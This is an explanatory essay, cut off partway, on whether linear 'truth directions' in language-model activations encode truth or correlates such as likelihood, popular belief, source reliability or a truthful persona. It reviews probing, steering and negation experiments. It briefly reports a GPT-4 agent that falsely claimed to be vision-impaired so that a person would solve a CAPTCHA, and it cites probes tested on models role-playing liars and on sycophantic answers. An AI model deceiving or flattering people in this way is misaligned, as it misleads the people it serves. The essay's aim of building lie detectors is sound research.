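# Whether Truth Directions in Language Models Encode Truth, Plausibility, Source Reliability or a Truthful Persona

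## What a truth direction is, and what else it might encode

Large language models, the neural networks that produce text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute long lists of numbers as they process a sentence. Since about 2022, several research groups have shown that they can often tell from these numbers whether the sentence is true. If we treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, the points for true sentences gather towards one side and those for false sentences towards the other. A truth direction is a direction in that space along which the two groups separate.

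Truth directions interest researchers partly because language models sometimes output falsehoods that they seem able to recognise as false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives the example of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 that claimed to be a vision-impaired human so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA for it. An internal signal of truth could expose such a lie even when nothing in the wording reveals it.

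But on a deflationary reading, a truth direction may encode a correlate of truth that helps predict text, rather than truth itself. True sentences tend to be more probable as text than false ones, more people believe them, and careful authors write them more often. Whether this reading is right hardly matters on easy examples, but it matters a good deal for a lie detector applied to a popular falsehood or to a true claim from a disreputable source.

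### Predicting text, and reading the predictor

Developers build a language model mainly by training it to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If "France" follows "The city of Paris is in", a probability of 0.9 for "France" gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over an enormous quantity of text. This phase is called pretraining. A later phase, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant.

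The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds something to that vector, drawing on earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) studies Meta's LLaMA3-8B most closely, and each activation in that model has 4,096 entries. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final layer's activation at the last position.

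A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off an activation. It multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. The version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use first subtracts the average activation, then computes

p(true) = σ(w · h), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where h is the centred activation and w the list of weights. A positive sum gives a probability above one half, a negative sum a probability below it. Since w is itself a vector in activation space, it points somewhere, and Poulis and colleagues define the truth direction at a layer as the w they find there.

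Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 5, 4 and 2, and three false ones the scores 3, 1 and 0. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every true statement above every false one gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but scores the false statements higher. Bürger and colleagues found a direction with an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on statements containing "not". That direction must track something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

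A high AUROC shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To investigate whether it does, researchers add a vector to the activations while the model runs (steering) and check whether the output changes as the vector's supposed meaning predicts.

### The standard recipe

Marks and Tegmark combined these pieces into a procedure that many later studies copy. They studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

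They first collected statements that were clearly true or false. One dataset follows the template "The city of [city] is in [country]"; others give English translations of Spanish words or compare two numbers. For the false city statements, they drew wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, a probe could have done well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. The first author, who speaks Spanish, deleted ambiguous translations by hand.

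To decide which activations to record, Marks and Tegmark gave the model a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and left the verdict, TRUE or FALSE, for the model to fill in. They then replaced individual activations with those from a second run in which the city was Toronto. Replacing activations strongly affected the verdict at the city's name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and just before the verdict. Activations at the name probably represent the city, and those just before the verdict the coming answer. A summary of the whole claim would most naturally be at the end of the statement, so they recorded there, at the full stop. Activations at the last word sometimes grouped by that word, with every "China" sentence in one cluster. For the recordings, they gave the model each statement alone, without asking whether it was true.

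The direction itself takes one subtraction. Average the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺, average those of the false statements to get μ⁻, and set

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The difference-of-means vector runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Logistic regression, the more common way to fit a probe, finds the boundary that best separates the two groups, so its direction will tilt to reduce interference from an unrelated feature that varies in the data. The difference of means doesn't tilt this way because it isn't optimized to separate the groups.

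The test is whether a probe works on a new topic, since one that has only learned about cities should fail on Spanish vocabulary. In the two larger models, probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than" together) classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Transfer was poorer when the training data lacked negations. Their explanation is that "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and such association goes with truth in plain city statements but with falsehood in negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements can therefore pick up a mixture of association and truth. Adding the negated statements to the training data cancels the association and leaves more of what the two sets share.

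Finally they steered. The model saw two Spanish examples with verdicts, then a third statement to judge, and they added θ to the activations at the end of that statement if it was false or subtracted θ if it was true. They measured the effect as a fraction:

effect = (verdict after steering − verdict before) / (usual verdict on the opposite class − verdict before),

where "verdict" is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Zero means that nothing changed, and one means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths, or the reverse. With θ taken from city statements and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for turning false to true and 0.97 for turning true to false. The logistic-regression direction from the same data managed 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Classification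 accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which direction the model uses.

The method still works on newer models. *Social Priors* (2026) used Bürger and colleagues' estimator to fit a direction of this type to four sets of 354 statements in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It then applied the frozen direction inside 15 models, and the AUROC on 200 held-out statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. The direction is less useful when false alarms must be very rare, because at a threshold that accepted 1% of false statements as true, the median probe identified only half of the true ones.

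Wording alone does not explain the success of truth probes either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the words of a source dataset, then tested them without retraining on the dataset to which a truth probe had to transfer. A classifier that had memorised city and country pairs scored 0.35 on the negated sentences, worse than guessing, because each negated sentence repeats a pair with the label flipped. The truth probes transferred substantially better than the word-based classifiers.

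"The truth direction" is shorthand, though, for whichever direction a particular set of statements brings out at a particular layer. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that, between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain city statements almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. This problem went away only in the middle layers. Asking the model whether the statement was correct also changed the probe's direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that the same model contained some truth directions that applied across many domains and others that were narrower. Their probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but were close to guessing (an AUROC of about 0.55) on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A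 probe trained on all the domains jointly did well on all of them. Steering along the most general directions slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along narrower ones improved them.

### A signal without labels

This doesn't explain why the direction exists. Pretraining text isn't labelled true or false, and the loss depends only on how well the model predicts the next token. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) illustrates the difficulty with two sources. The CDC, the American public health agency, writes that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe. InfoWars, a conspiracy-theory outlet, writes that DNA contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. Training penalises the model for predicting either text badly, so on a simple view of language models, the model should learn which claim is more frequent but need not learn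 which is true.

Something in the training text must lead a model to distinguish true statements from false ones, either because the distinction helps it predict text or as a by-product. Joshi and colleagues suggest that truthful authors resemble one another enough for a model to learn them as a type. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so judging whether one is true helps a model predict the next. Both proposals explain the direction by its usefulness for prediction. But a correlate of truth might predict text as well as truth does, or better, so the direction may encode that correlate instead. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that truth is mixed with style, topic and frequency in natural text, so a probe on ordinary text may find one of those instead. Better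 probes have not removed this concern. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists as a limitation that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

### The rival contents

We have to define each of these possibilities exactly before we can test them. Let s be a statement and c the text before it.

Truth depends on s and on how the world is. The context c matters only where it determines what the words refer to. Experiments compare probes with labels from people and reference works, not with truth directly. Poulis and colleagues state that they count a statement as true when it agrees with the dataset's label.

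The likelihood of the text is p(s | c), the probability that the statement s comes next given the preceding text c. A language model computes it by multiplying the probabilities of the statement's tokens, each given the text before it. Long sentences and rare words lower the likelihood whether or not the statement is true, so it makes sense to compare statements that differ in only one place. In the city template, this means comparing the probability of "France" with that of "Vietnam" after the same opening words.

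How widely people believe a statement can be measured, for example, by the share who would agree with it if asked. "Plausibility" can mean either this or likelihood, and the two can differ a great deal. Everyone believes that a horse is larger than a teaspoon, but hardly anyone writes it down. Marks and Tegmark ran a control for likelihood, but they did not try to distinguish truth from what is widely believed, or from what educated people believe. Their statements were too uncontroversial to test those distinctions.

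Source reliability is P(author asserts truths | c), an estimate, based on the passage so far, of how often its author gets things right. It cannot depend on s before the model processes s.

The probability that a truthful persona would write a statement s is p(s | truthful persona). Joshi and colleagues describe each author, or agent, by a set of parameters for beliefs and style, and treat a persona as a distribution over similar agents. On that model, this probability is the average of p(s | agent) over the agents in the truthful cluster. Here too, it is useful to compare s with a rival statement in the same style. Unlike source reliability, this probability is a property of the statement, so it stays high even if a crank writes something that a careful encyclopaedist would also write.

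People often run these two author-based readings together, and they are in fact connected. Divide authors crudely into reliable and unreliable. By Bayes' rule, reading s changes the odds that the author is reliable as follows:

odds after s = odds before s × p(s | reliable) / p(s | unreliable).

The odds are those that the author is reliable, and the ratio on the right measures how much the statement changes them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reliable author is three times as likely as an unreliable one to write a true sentence, and a third as likely to write a false one. If a pamphlet's text so far implies a 10% chance that its author is reliable, one true sentence raises that chance to 25%. If the chance for an encyclopaedia article is 95%, one false sentence lowers it to about 86%. A direction that encodes source reliability would therefore place the encyclopaedia's false sentence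 well above the pamphlet's true one.

Without context, and starting from even odds that the author is reliable, a true sentence raises that probability to 75% and a false one lowers it to 25%, so reliability ranks the statements in the same order as truth. In the standard recipe, every statement stands alone and has the same style. Accurate probes on these bare statements therefore cannot rule out source reliability. Ruling it out requires statements embedded in passages whose authors seem more or less reliable than the statement alone would suggest. Accurate probes on bare statements do show that the model checks each statement's content, since there is no context or difference in style to produce the ranking.

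The truthful persona is much harder to distinguish from truth. A truthful author writes what he believes. On topics where such authors have beliefs and those beliefs are true, p(s | truthful persona) will be high for true statements and low for false ones, so no dataset limited to those topics can show whether a direction encodes truth or the truthful persona. Some definitions in the literature remove the distinction entirely. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with what most domain experts agree on. In the simplified world of Ravfogel and colleagues, the true attribute of a subject is the one that is frequent in the training data. Results under such definitions are evidence about expert consensus or majority agreement, and extending them to truth requires an argument that the experiments do not supply.

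### Five cases

The readings differ in what they predict only for unusual statements, and the table shows their predictions for five of these. "High" means that the direction should group the statement with ordinary truths, and "low" means that it should group it with ordinary falsehoods, compared with a matching statement that differs in the crucial word or number. Source reliability here means how reliable the source seems from the surrounding text and its style.

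| Case | Truth | Likelihood of the text | Widely believed | Source reliability | Truthful persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common misconception: "Ostriches bury their heads in the sand" | Low | High, if the myth outnumbers its corrections | High | Depends on the passage | Low |
| A true claim made by a crank: "The Moon orbits the Earth", in a pamphlet on faked Moon landings | High | Reduced, because the passage makes falsehoods likelier | High | Low | High |
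| A falsehood in encyclopedic style: "Indium is a soft metal with the symbol As" | Low | Low at the false word | Low | High | Low |
| An error shared by all experts, in a textbook | Low | High | High | High | High |
| A sum nobody has written down: 4,817 + 2,396 = 7,213 | High | High only if the model can add | No opinion exists | Depends on the passage | High only if the model can add |

Misconceptions are the easiest way to separate truth from popularity, and benchmarks contain many of them. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a study of surface cues in such benchmarks, uses the beliefs that ostriches bury their heads in the sand and that carrots dramatically improve night vision. Misconceptions are harder to use for separating truth from likelihood. Famous myths attract debunkers, so the correction may appear in writing more often than the myth. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's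 own probabilities before counting a result for or against the view that the direction encodes likelihood. Misconceptions don't distinguish truth from a truthful persona, because a truthful expert would also reject them.

The crank's correct astronomy and the encyclopaedia's wrong symbol for indium (As, which is arsenic, instead of In) are useful as a pair. In both cases the author's reliability conflicts with the truth of the claim, but in opposite directions, so a probe that leans towards "true" or "false" overall will get one of them wrong. If a truth direction scores the crank's claim as false and the encyclopaedia's as true, it encodes the source. If it does the reverse, it encodes something about the statement, though not necessarily truth.

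Only an error shared by all the experts would fully separate truth from the truthful persona, and such a case is nearly impossible to use because the experimenter would have to know better than all the experts to label the statement false. Past errors are a partial substitute. Textbooks of the 1940s gave the human chromosome number as 48, and biologists established only in the 1950s that it is 46. An experimenter could test this error on a model trained only on text up to 1950. But the model would have to infer the correct number from other evidence in that text to classify "48" as false. If the text contained no such evidence, the model's failure would show ignorance and leave open what the direction encodes.

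Sums that nobody has written down are a more practical test. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and most have probably never appeared in a written addition, so neither popular belief nor a memorized sentence can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The nearest evidence comes from Poulis and colleagues, who tested sums such as 37 + 15 = 52, with wrong answers at most ten away from the right one. Correct and incorrect sums separated along a direction, but in later layers than city facts did, which is consistent with the network having to compute the result first. At layer 25, a probe trained only on single-step arithmetic also separated true statements about cities from false ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.96. This is some evidence against the idea that the direction encodes what people widely believe, though sums with numbers this small are often written down.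 Correct and incorrect equations became increasingly mixed when they had two or three operations, but this may be because the models, which had at most nine billion parameters, were bad at the arithmetic.

The truthful persona hypothesis could also explain how a model judges an equation such as one adding 4,817 and 2,396, even if that sum is not in its training data. Joshi and colleagues say that on their hypothesis a model could not generalise to contexts where its training data held no truthful statements, but correct addition is common in text, so the model could learn that a truthful author adds correctly. To predict what that author would write after the equals sign, however, the model has to add the two numbers itself, which is the same calculation it would need to check whether the equation is true.

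## Tests of plausibility on plain true and false statements

Plausibility is the natural place to begin because it can be tested on single sentences, while tests of source reliability or the truthful persona need passages with a recognisable author. Most of the evidence concerns plausibility in the sense of the likelihood a language model assigns to a statement, which researchers can compute for any statement and compare with the truth direction. Plausibility in the sense of how widely people believe a statement is harder to test. Measuring it requires asking people, and most people's beliefs about simple facts are true, which makes belief hard to separate from truth.

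### Likely text and true text

In a 2023 control, Marks and Tegmark had a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens each. Each passage ended with either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. One passage breaks off during a market report on sweaters, another during a programmer's question about the web framework Django. Such passages make no factual claim, so a probe trained to tell the likely endings from the unlikely ones should learn likelihood rather than truth. If truth directions merely encode likelihood, the same probe should also separate true statements from false ones.

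It did so on some datasets and did worse than guessing on others. The reason is that truth and likelihood are related differently in each dataset, as Marks and Tegmark found when they compared the labels with the log probabilities from LLaMA-2-70B:

| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| City locations | 0.85 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Negated city locations | −0.63 |
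| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 |

After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. The likelihood probes were accurate on the plain Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, and did worse than guessing mainly on datasets where the two conflict.

The success of ordinary truth probes on negated statements is stronger evidence against the likelihood explanation. A direction that encoded likelihood would rank most plain statements correctly but most negated ones backwards. Bürger and colleagues fitted a direction to plain and negated statements on five of six topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with each topic held out. The AUROC was close to 1 on both plain and negated statements. No ranking by likelihood could achieve this unless the probabilities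 in LLaMA3-8B, the model they tested, follow a very different pattern from those in LLaMA-2-70B.

The difference-of-means direction from the likelihood data classifies statements badly but steers the 13-billion-parameter model surprisingly well. When Marks and Tegmark used it to shift the model's answers on false statements toward "true", the effect was 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the reverse. Their best truth direction had effects of 0.85 and 0.97. They leave the likelihood direction's effect as an open question, but suggest it may be due to the correlation of 0.95 between likelihood and truth in the plain Spanish translations, the only statements they steered on. If so, the test is weak evidence about which of the two properties the model relies on. Negated translations would make a better test, because a model that judges those correctly cannot be treating likelihood as a sign of truth.

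In the likelihood data, the hundredth most probable token will often be ungrammatical or nonsensical, so the probe may have learned to detect an odd last word rather than an unlikely claim. The argument from negated statements is a better reason for rejecting likelihood as an explanation, because it doesn't depend on this probe.

### Probes that failed on "not"

Negation had already been a problem for truth probes a few months before that control. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a truth probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published the same year, which was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They trained it on activations from a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, using statements about animals, companies, chemical elements and other topics, and held back one topic for testing. On the held-back scientific facts,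 its accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer.

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the scientific facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Accuracy this far below 50% means that the probe tended to reverse the labels, which is what we would expect if it had learned likelihood or association. Retraining the probe on the plain versions of these facts and 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not in even slightly different ones. They also have conceptual doubts about inferring beliefs from activations with supervised probes.

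Bürger and colleagues replied with a simple model of where the activations lie. It says that the activation for a statement is roughly

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τq t_P,

where μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and q is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for every topic, and ordinary least squares finds them. They call t_G the general truth direction and t_P, which ranks negated statements backwards, the polarity-sensitive one.

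Working out the product τq shows what t_P might encode:

| Statement | τ | q | τq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The product is 1 whenever the city is in the country, whether the sentence affirms or denies it. So t_P behaves like a direction for association, and likelihood follows the same pattern. The deflationary reading is therefore partly right, because the activations contain a direction that tracks only a correlate of truth, but they also contain t_G.

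The model also explains why a probe trained only on plain statements can fail. In such data q is always 1, so nothing distinguishes the two vectors, and the difference of means is θ = 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated statements, the average true activation differs from the average false one by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap in the probe's scores between true and false negated statements is then

θ · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

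If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the two vectors have the same length, it performs at chance, and if t_G is longer, it transfers to negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues showed that the balance between t_P and t_G changes with depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G only about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. This fits the reversal on negated statements that they found in layers 4 to 10, although they used logistic-regression probes, for which the formula holds only approximately. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12 of a closely related model, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture as one stage of a transition across layers.

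Marks and Tegmark had noticed a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite for plain and negated statements. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and finally they aligned. The simplest interpretation is that the network first computes whether the city and country go together and then adjusts for "not". The second step would be unnecessary if the network represented only the likelihood of the text.

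Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failures to the language models instead of the probes, arguing that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B.

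However, success required only an AUROC above 0.5, so six out of six means only that no topic came out reversed. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where association and truth are about equally strong according to Poulis and colleagues. A deeper layer might have given a better score, so part of the apparent effect of capability could be an effect of layer depth.

In a separate, more decisive control from the same study, Bao and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, and the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes were not flexible enough to create a truth direction on their own, so the direction must come from training.

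None of these replies fully explains the original failure. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layer 52, layer 56 and the last layer of a 60-layer model, so an explanation based on early layers does not apply. Their model was older, their probe was nonlinear, and they recorded activations at the last word rather than at the full stop, where the summary of a claim seems to be. Any of these differences might be responsible. The replies do show that a linear probe ranks both kinds of statement correctly when the training data include negated statements and the layer is suitable, so the failure is not general.

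### Statements that are neither true nor false

The likelihood explanation can also be tested on statements that have no truth value. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) includes several thousand of these, written with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Others assign invented drugs to invented diseases or define invented words. The names occur neither in the real world nor in fiction, so a model cannot have learned anything about them.

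Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that 21 models gave to the last part of true, false and made-up statements. On average, true statements ranked highest, followed by false ones, then statements about fictional places and things, and finally statements with invented names. A direction that encoded likelihood should therefore place the statements with invented names beyond the false ones, while a direction that encoded the model's confidence that a statement is true should place them somewhere between the true and false ones.

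Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three probes, including the difference of means, that were trained only on true and false statements, and let each one abstain through conformal prediction. This method uses a separate set of labelled statements to turn each probe score into a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. They counted a statement as neither true nor false if its set contained both labels or was empty.

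The probes abstained too rarely and often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, which matches neither prediction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad infer that these probes find proxies that only partly reflect truth. But a linear probe must give every activation some score, and training on true and false statements does not constrain the score of a sentence about the invented Staakess. The result is a serious warning for anyone who wants to use such a probe as a lie detector, but weaker evidence about what the direction encodes.

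They then built a probe that uses every token in the statement, not only the last. It combines three classifiers, each of which separates one kind of statement (true, false or invented) from the rest. This probe did much better, and its "true" and "false" directions were far from exact opposites. Their effective rank was 1.93, where 1 means they lie on a single line and 2 means they are at right angles. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not represent falsehood simply as the opposite of truth.

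The two directions may fail to be opposites at least partly because both classifiers have to separate real names from invented ones. Both directions will therefore tilt towards whatever distinguishes real names, so they would not be opposites even if true and false statements about real places lay along one line.

Their steering test is also hard to interpret. They stopped the model just before the end of a true statement, steered it, and measured how much more the probability of the correct ending changed than that of a random ending. Their direction had the largest effect, with a standardised score of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for the difference-of-means direction. But the correct ending of a plain statement is usually also the likely one, so a direction for likelihood could have had a similar effect.

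Dies and colleagues asked how far statements without a truth value can move the boundary between true and not true. They kept the invented statements and added ones from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which a model has probably seen in training. They first trained the probe with both groups labelled as not true, then retrained it with one group relabelled as true. They measured the retraction rate, which is the share of factually true statements that the original probe accepted and the retrained one rejected.

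The boundary hardly moved. Retraction rates were below 2% for city locations, below 4% for medical statements and below 8% for word definitions. Relabelling invented statements often caused at least as many retractions as relabelling fictional ones, but with rates this low the difference is small. This stability is weak evidence of a robust truth direction, because the relabelling enlarges the "true" class without labelling any real fact false, and so does little to push real facts across the boundary.

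The models' answers were far less stable. When Dies and colleagues placed 100 of the invented statements before a question about a real city, the median model rejected just over half of the true statements it had previously accepted. After 100 fictional statements, it rejected between 17% and 27%. A person who had read 100 sentences about places like Staakess might also decide that the rest of the page was fiction, and the models were allowed to answer "neither true nor false". Dies and colleagues ran the probes on each statement alone, so the experiment does not show whether the truth direction would also have changed.

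### One direction or many

If a model has a single feature for truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on every other subject that the model can judge. Some results come close to this. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier only on simple facts, then applied it to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct as it played characters such as an estate agent with a reason to hide a termite problem. The classifier separated 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 94% accuracy.

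Other results suggest many separate truth directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, June 2025) argues that the directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles. It studies whether a model's own answers are correct, and Poulis and colleagues point out that this differs from whether a statement the model reads is true. Even so, the result seems to make a shared feature unlikely.

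Ying and colleagues object that the angle between two probes is a poor measure of what they have in common. Their activations had 8,192 entries but varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Along the other dimensions a probe's weights make almost no difference to its scores, though they still affect the angle. They therefore compare two probes a and b by

r = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1, and that the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The probes are at right angles, yet r = (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98.

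In Ying and colleagues' data, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred from one dataset to another, while the cosine of the angle explained 56%. The near-perfect fit is partly expected, because r is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates the test set well, another whose scores closely follow it must do so too. The objection to the angle still holds, because nearly orthogonal directions can carry almost the same information.

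They propose the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that general and narrow truth directions exist side by side. To isolate them in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they trained a probe on all their datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction was at least 85% accurate on every dataset. After removing the shared directions, they trained a separate probe on each dataset. Each probe did well on its own dataset but was close to guessing on the others. Erasing the information that predicted one type of truth left probes that still transferred to some types but not others.

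However, the general direction may not encode truth. One of the five types of statement on which probes transferred well was fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Dies and colleagues label such claims as neither true nor false, although a reader could take this one as a correct claim about the novel. The ethical statements are harder to reconcile with a truth direction, because the label for a statement such as "I told the jury the correct information" records whether the behaviour is ethical, not whether it happened. A direction that separates good conduct from bad and correct boiling points from incorrect ones seems to encode something broader than truth, perhaps whether a sentence is acceptable by the standards of its subject.

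In another dataset, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because the user expects false ones. A probe for the truth of the statement itself should rank this set backwards, with an AUROC near 0, but the probes trained on the five ordinary types performed close to chance. The probe trained on everything did well, so it must have scored true statements above false ones in the ordinary sets and below them in this one. Its direction therefore does not simply encode whether a statement is true.

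The success of joint training does not show that the model has a general feature either. Suppose that one direction separates true from false statements about cities but not about arithmetic, while another does the reverse. Adding the two gives a direction that works on both topics, though the model may never use it. Ying and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their steering results in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering along the narrow directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, and steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues note that the general direction also includes variation related to flattery, which would count against it on a test of factual knowledge.

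Post-training accounts for only part of the fragmentation, because transfer was already imperfect before it. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the ordinary types and tested them on answers changed to please a user. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' AUROC was 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 afterwards. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

A probe can also fail to transfer within a single subject. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on statements listing two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements listing five, while one trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The model had evidently done some of the counting but represented the result along a different direction. Poulis and colleagues could not rule out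 an effect of sentence length, since longer lists make longer sentences.

These failures are evidence against both a single truth feature and a single truthful persona. An author who knows where Munich is can also count German cities, so a model that represented such authors as one type would have reason to use one direction for both tasks. Wide transfer would support either hypothesis. Either could also be revised to fit the failures, by supposing that a model has several personas, one for each kind of expert, or several truth features, each built from whatever information settles questions in its subject. We can therefore use transfer to judge how unified the representation is, but not whether it represents truth or the habits of truthful authors.

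### Popular belief and the remaining cases

The experiments with negation do almost nothing to rule out that truth directions encode popular belief. People who believe that Paris is in France also reject the statement that it is not, so their beliefs match the truth on both plain and negated statements.

One of Marks and Tegmark's harder test sets includes claims about popular misconceptions, such as "Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous" (male platypuses are). But an older GPT-3 model wrote these statements, human raters labelled them, and Marks and Tegmark kept only those on which the raters agreed. The labels therefore reflect what the raters believed, so a probe that matches them could be tracking either belief or truth.

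Obscure facts are more useful for distinguishing truth from popular agreement. Most people would have to guess whether indium has the symbol As, yet the general direction found by Bürger and colleagues separated true and false claims about chemical symbols well. A direction that tracked the share of the public who agree with a claim should have separated them poorly. This argument relies on a guess about what the public would answer. It also doesn't rule out a direction that tracks the beliefs of people who write about chemistry, since they know the symbol.

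Results on arithmetic support the same conclusion. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on equations with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, because few people can have a prior opinion about them. These probes transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the prompt contained just the statement. When the prompt asked the model to assess the statement, the mean AUROC rose to 0.96 on a group of tasks that included negated facts. A direction that works on unfamiliar equations and on negated city statements is unlikely to encode popular belief or likelihood. However, the equations used numbers below 100, so the test only approximates one with sums that nobody has written down.

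That sum is the only one of the earlier table's five cases that these experiments come close to testing. They include a few misconceptions but give no separate results for them, and they include no error that all experts share. Testing the crank's true claim about the Moon and the encyclopaedia's false one about indium would require a passage around each statement. Bürger and colleagues did use the sentence "Indium has the symbol As", but on its own it gives a model no reason to trust whoever wrote it.

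## Source reliability as a rival to truth

Unlike the sentence about indium, most sentences in pretraining text appear on a page with a style, earlier claims and often a named publisher, which are all evidence of how often the author is right. Estimating that reliability helps a model predict the text that follows, so training could produce a feature for source reliability whether or not it also produces one for truth.

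### What a predictor gains by judging the author

Suppose that half of all authors are reliable and half are careless. Reliable authors make true claims 90% of the time, careless ones 50% of the time. Before reading anything, a model should expect a claim to be true with probability 0.70, the average of the two. It then reads three claims that it already knows to be true. A reliable author would write three truths in a row with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and a careless one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Since the two types are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

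P(reliable | three truths) = 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 0.85.

The next claim is then true with probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84. If the passage had opened with one known falsehood instead, the probability that the author is reliable would be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17, and the next claim would be true with probability about 0.57. One falsehood is nearly as strong evidence about the author as three truths, because reliable authors seldom make mistakes.

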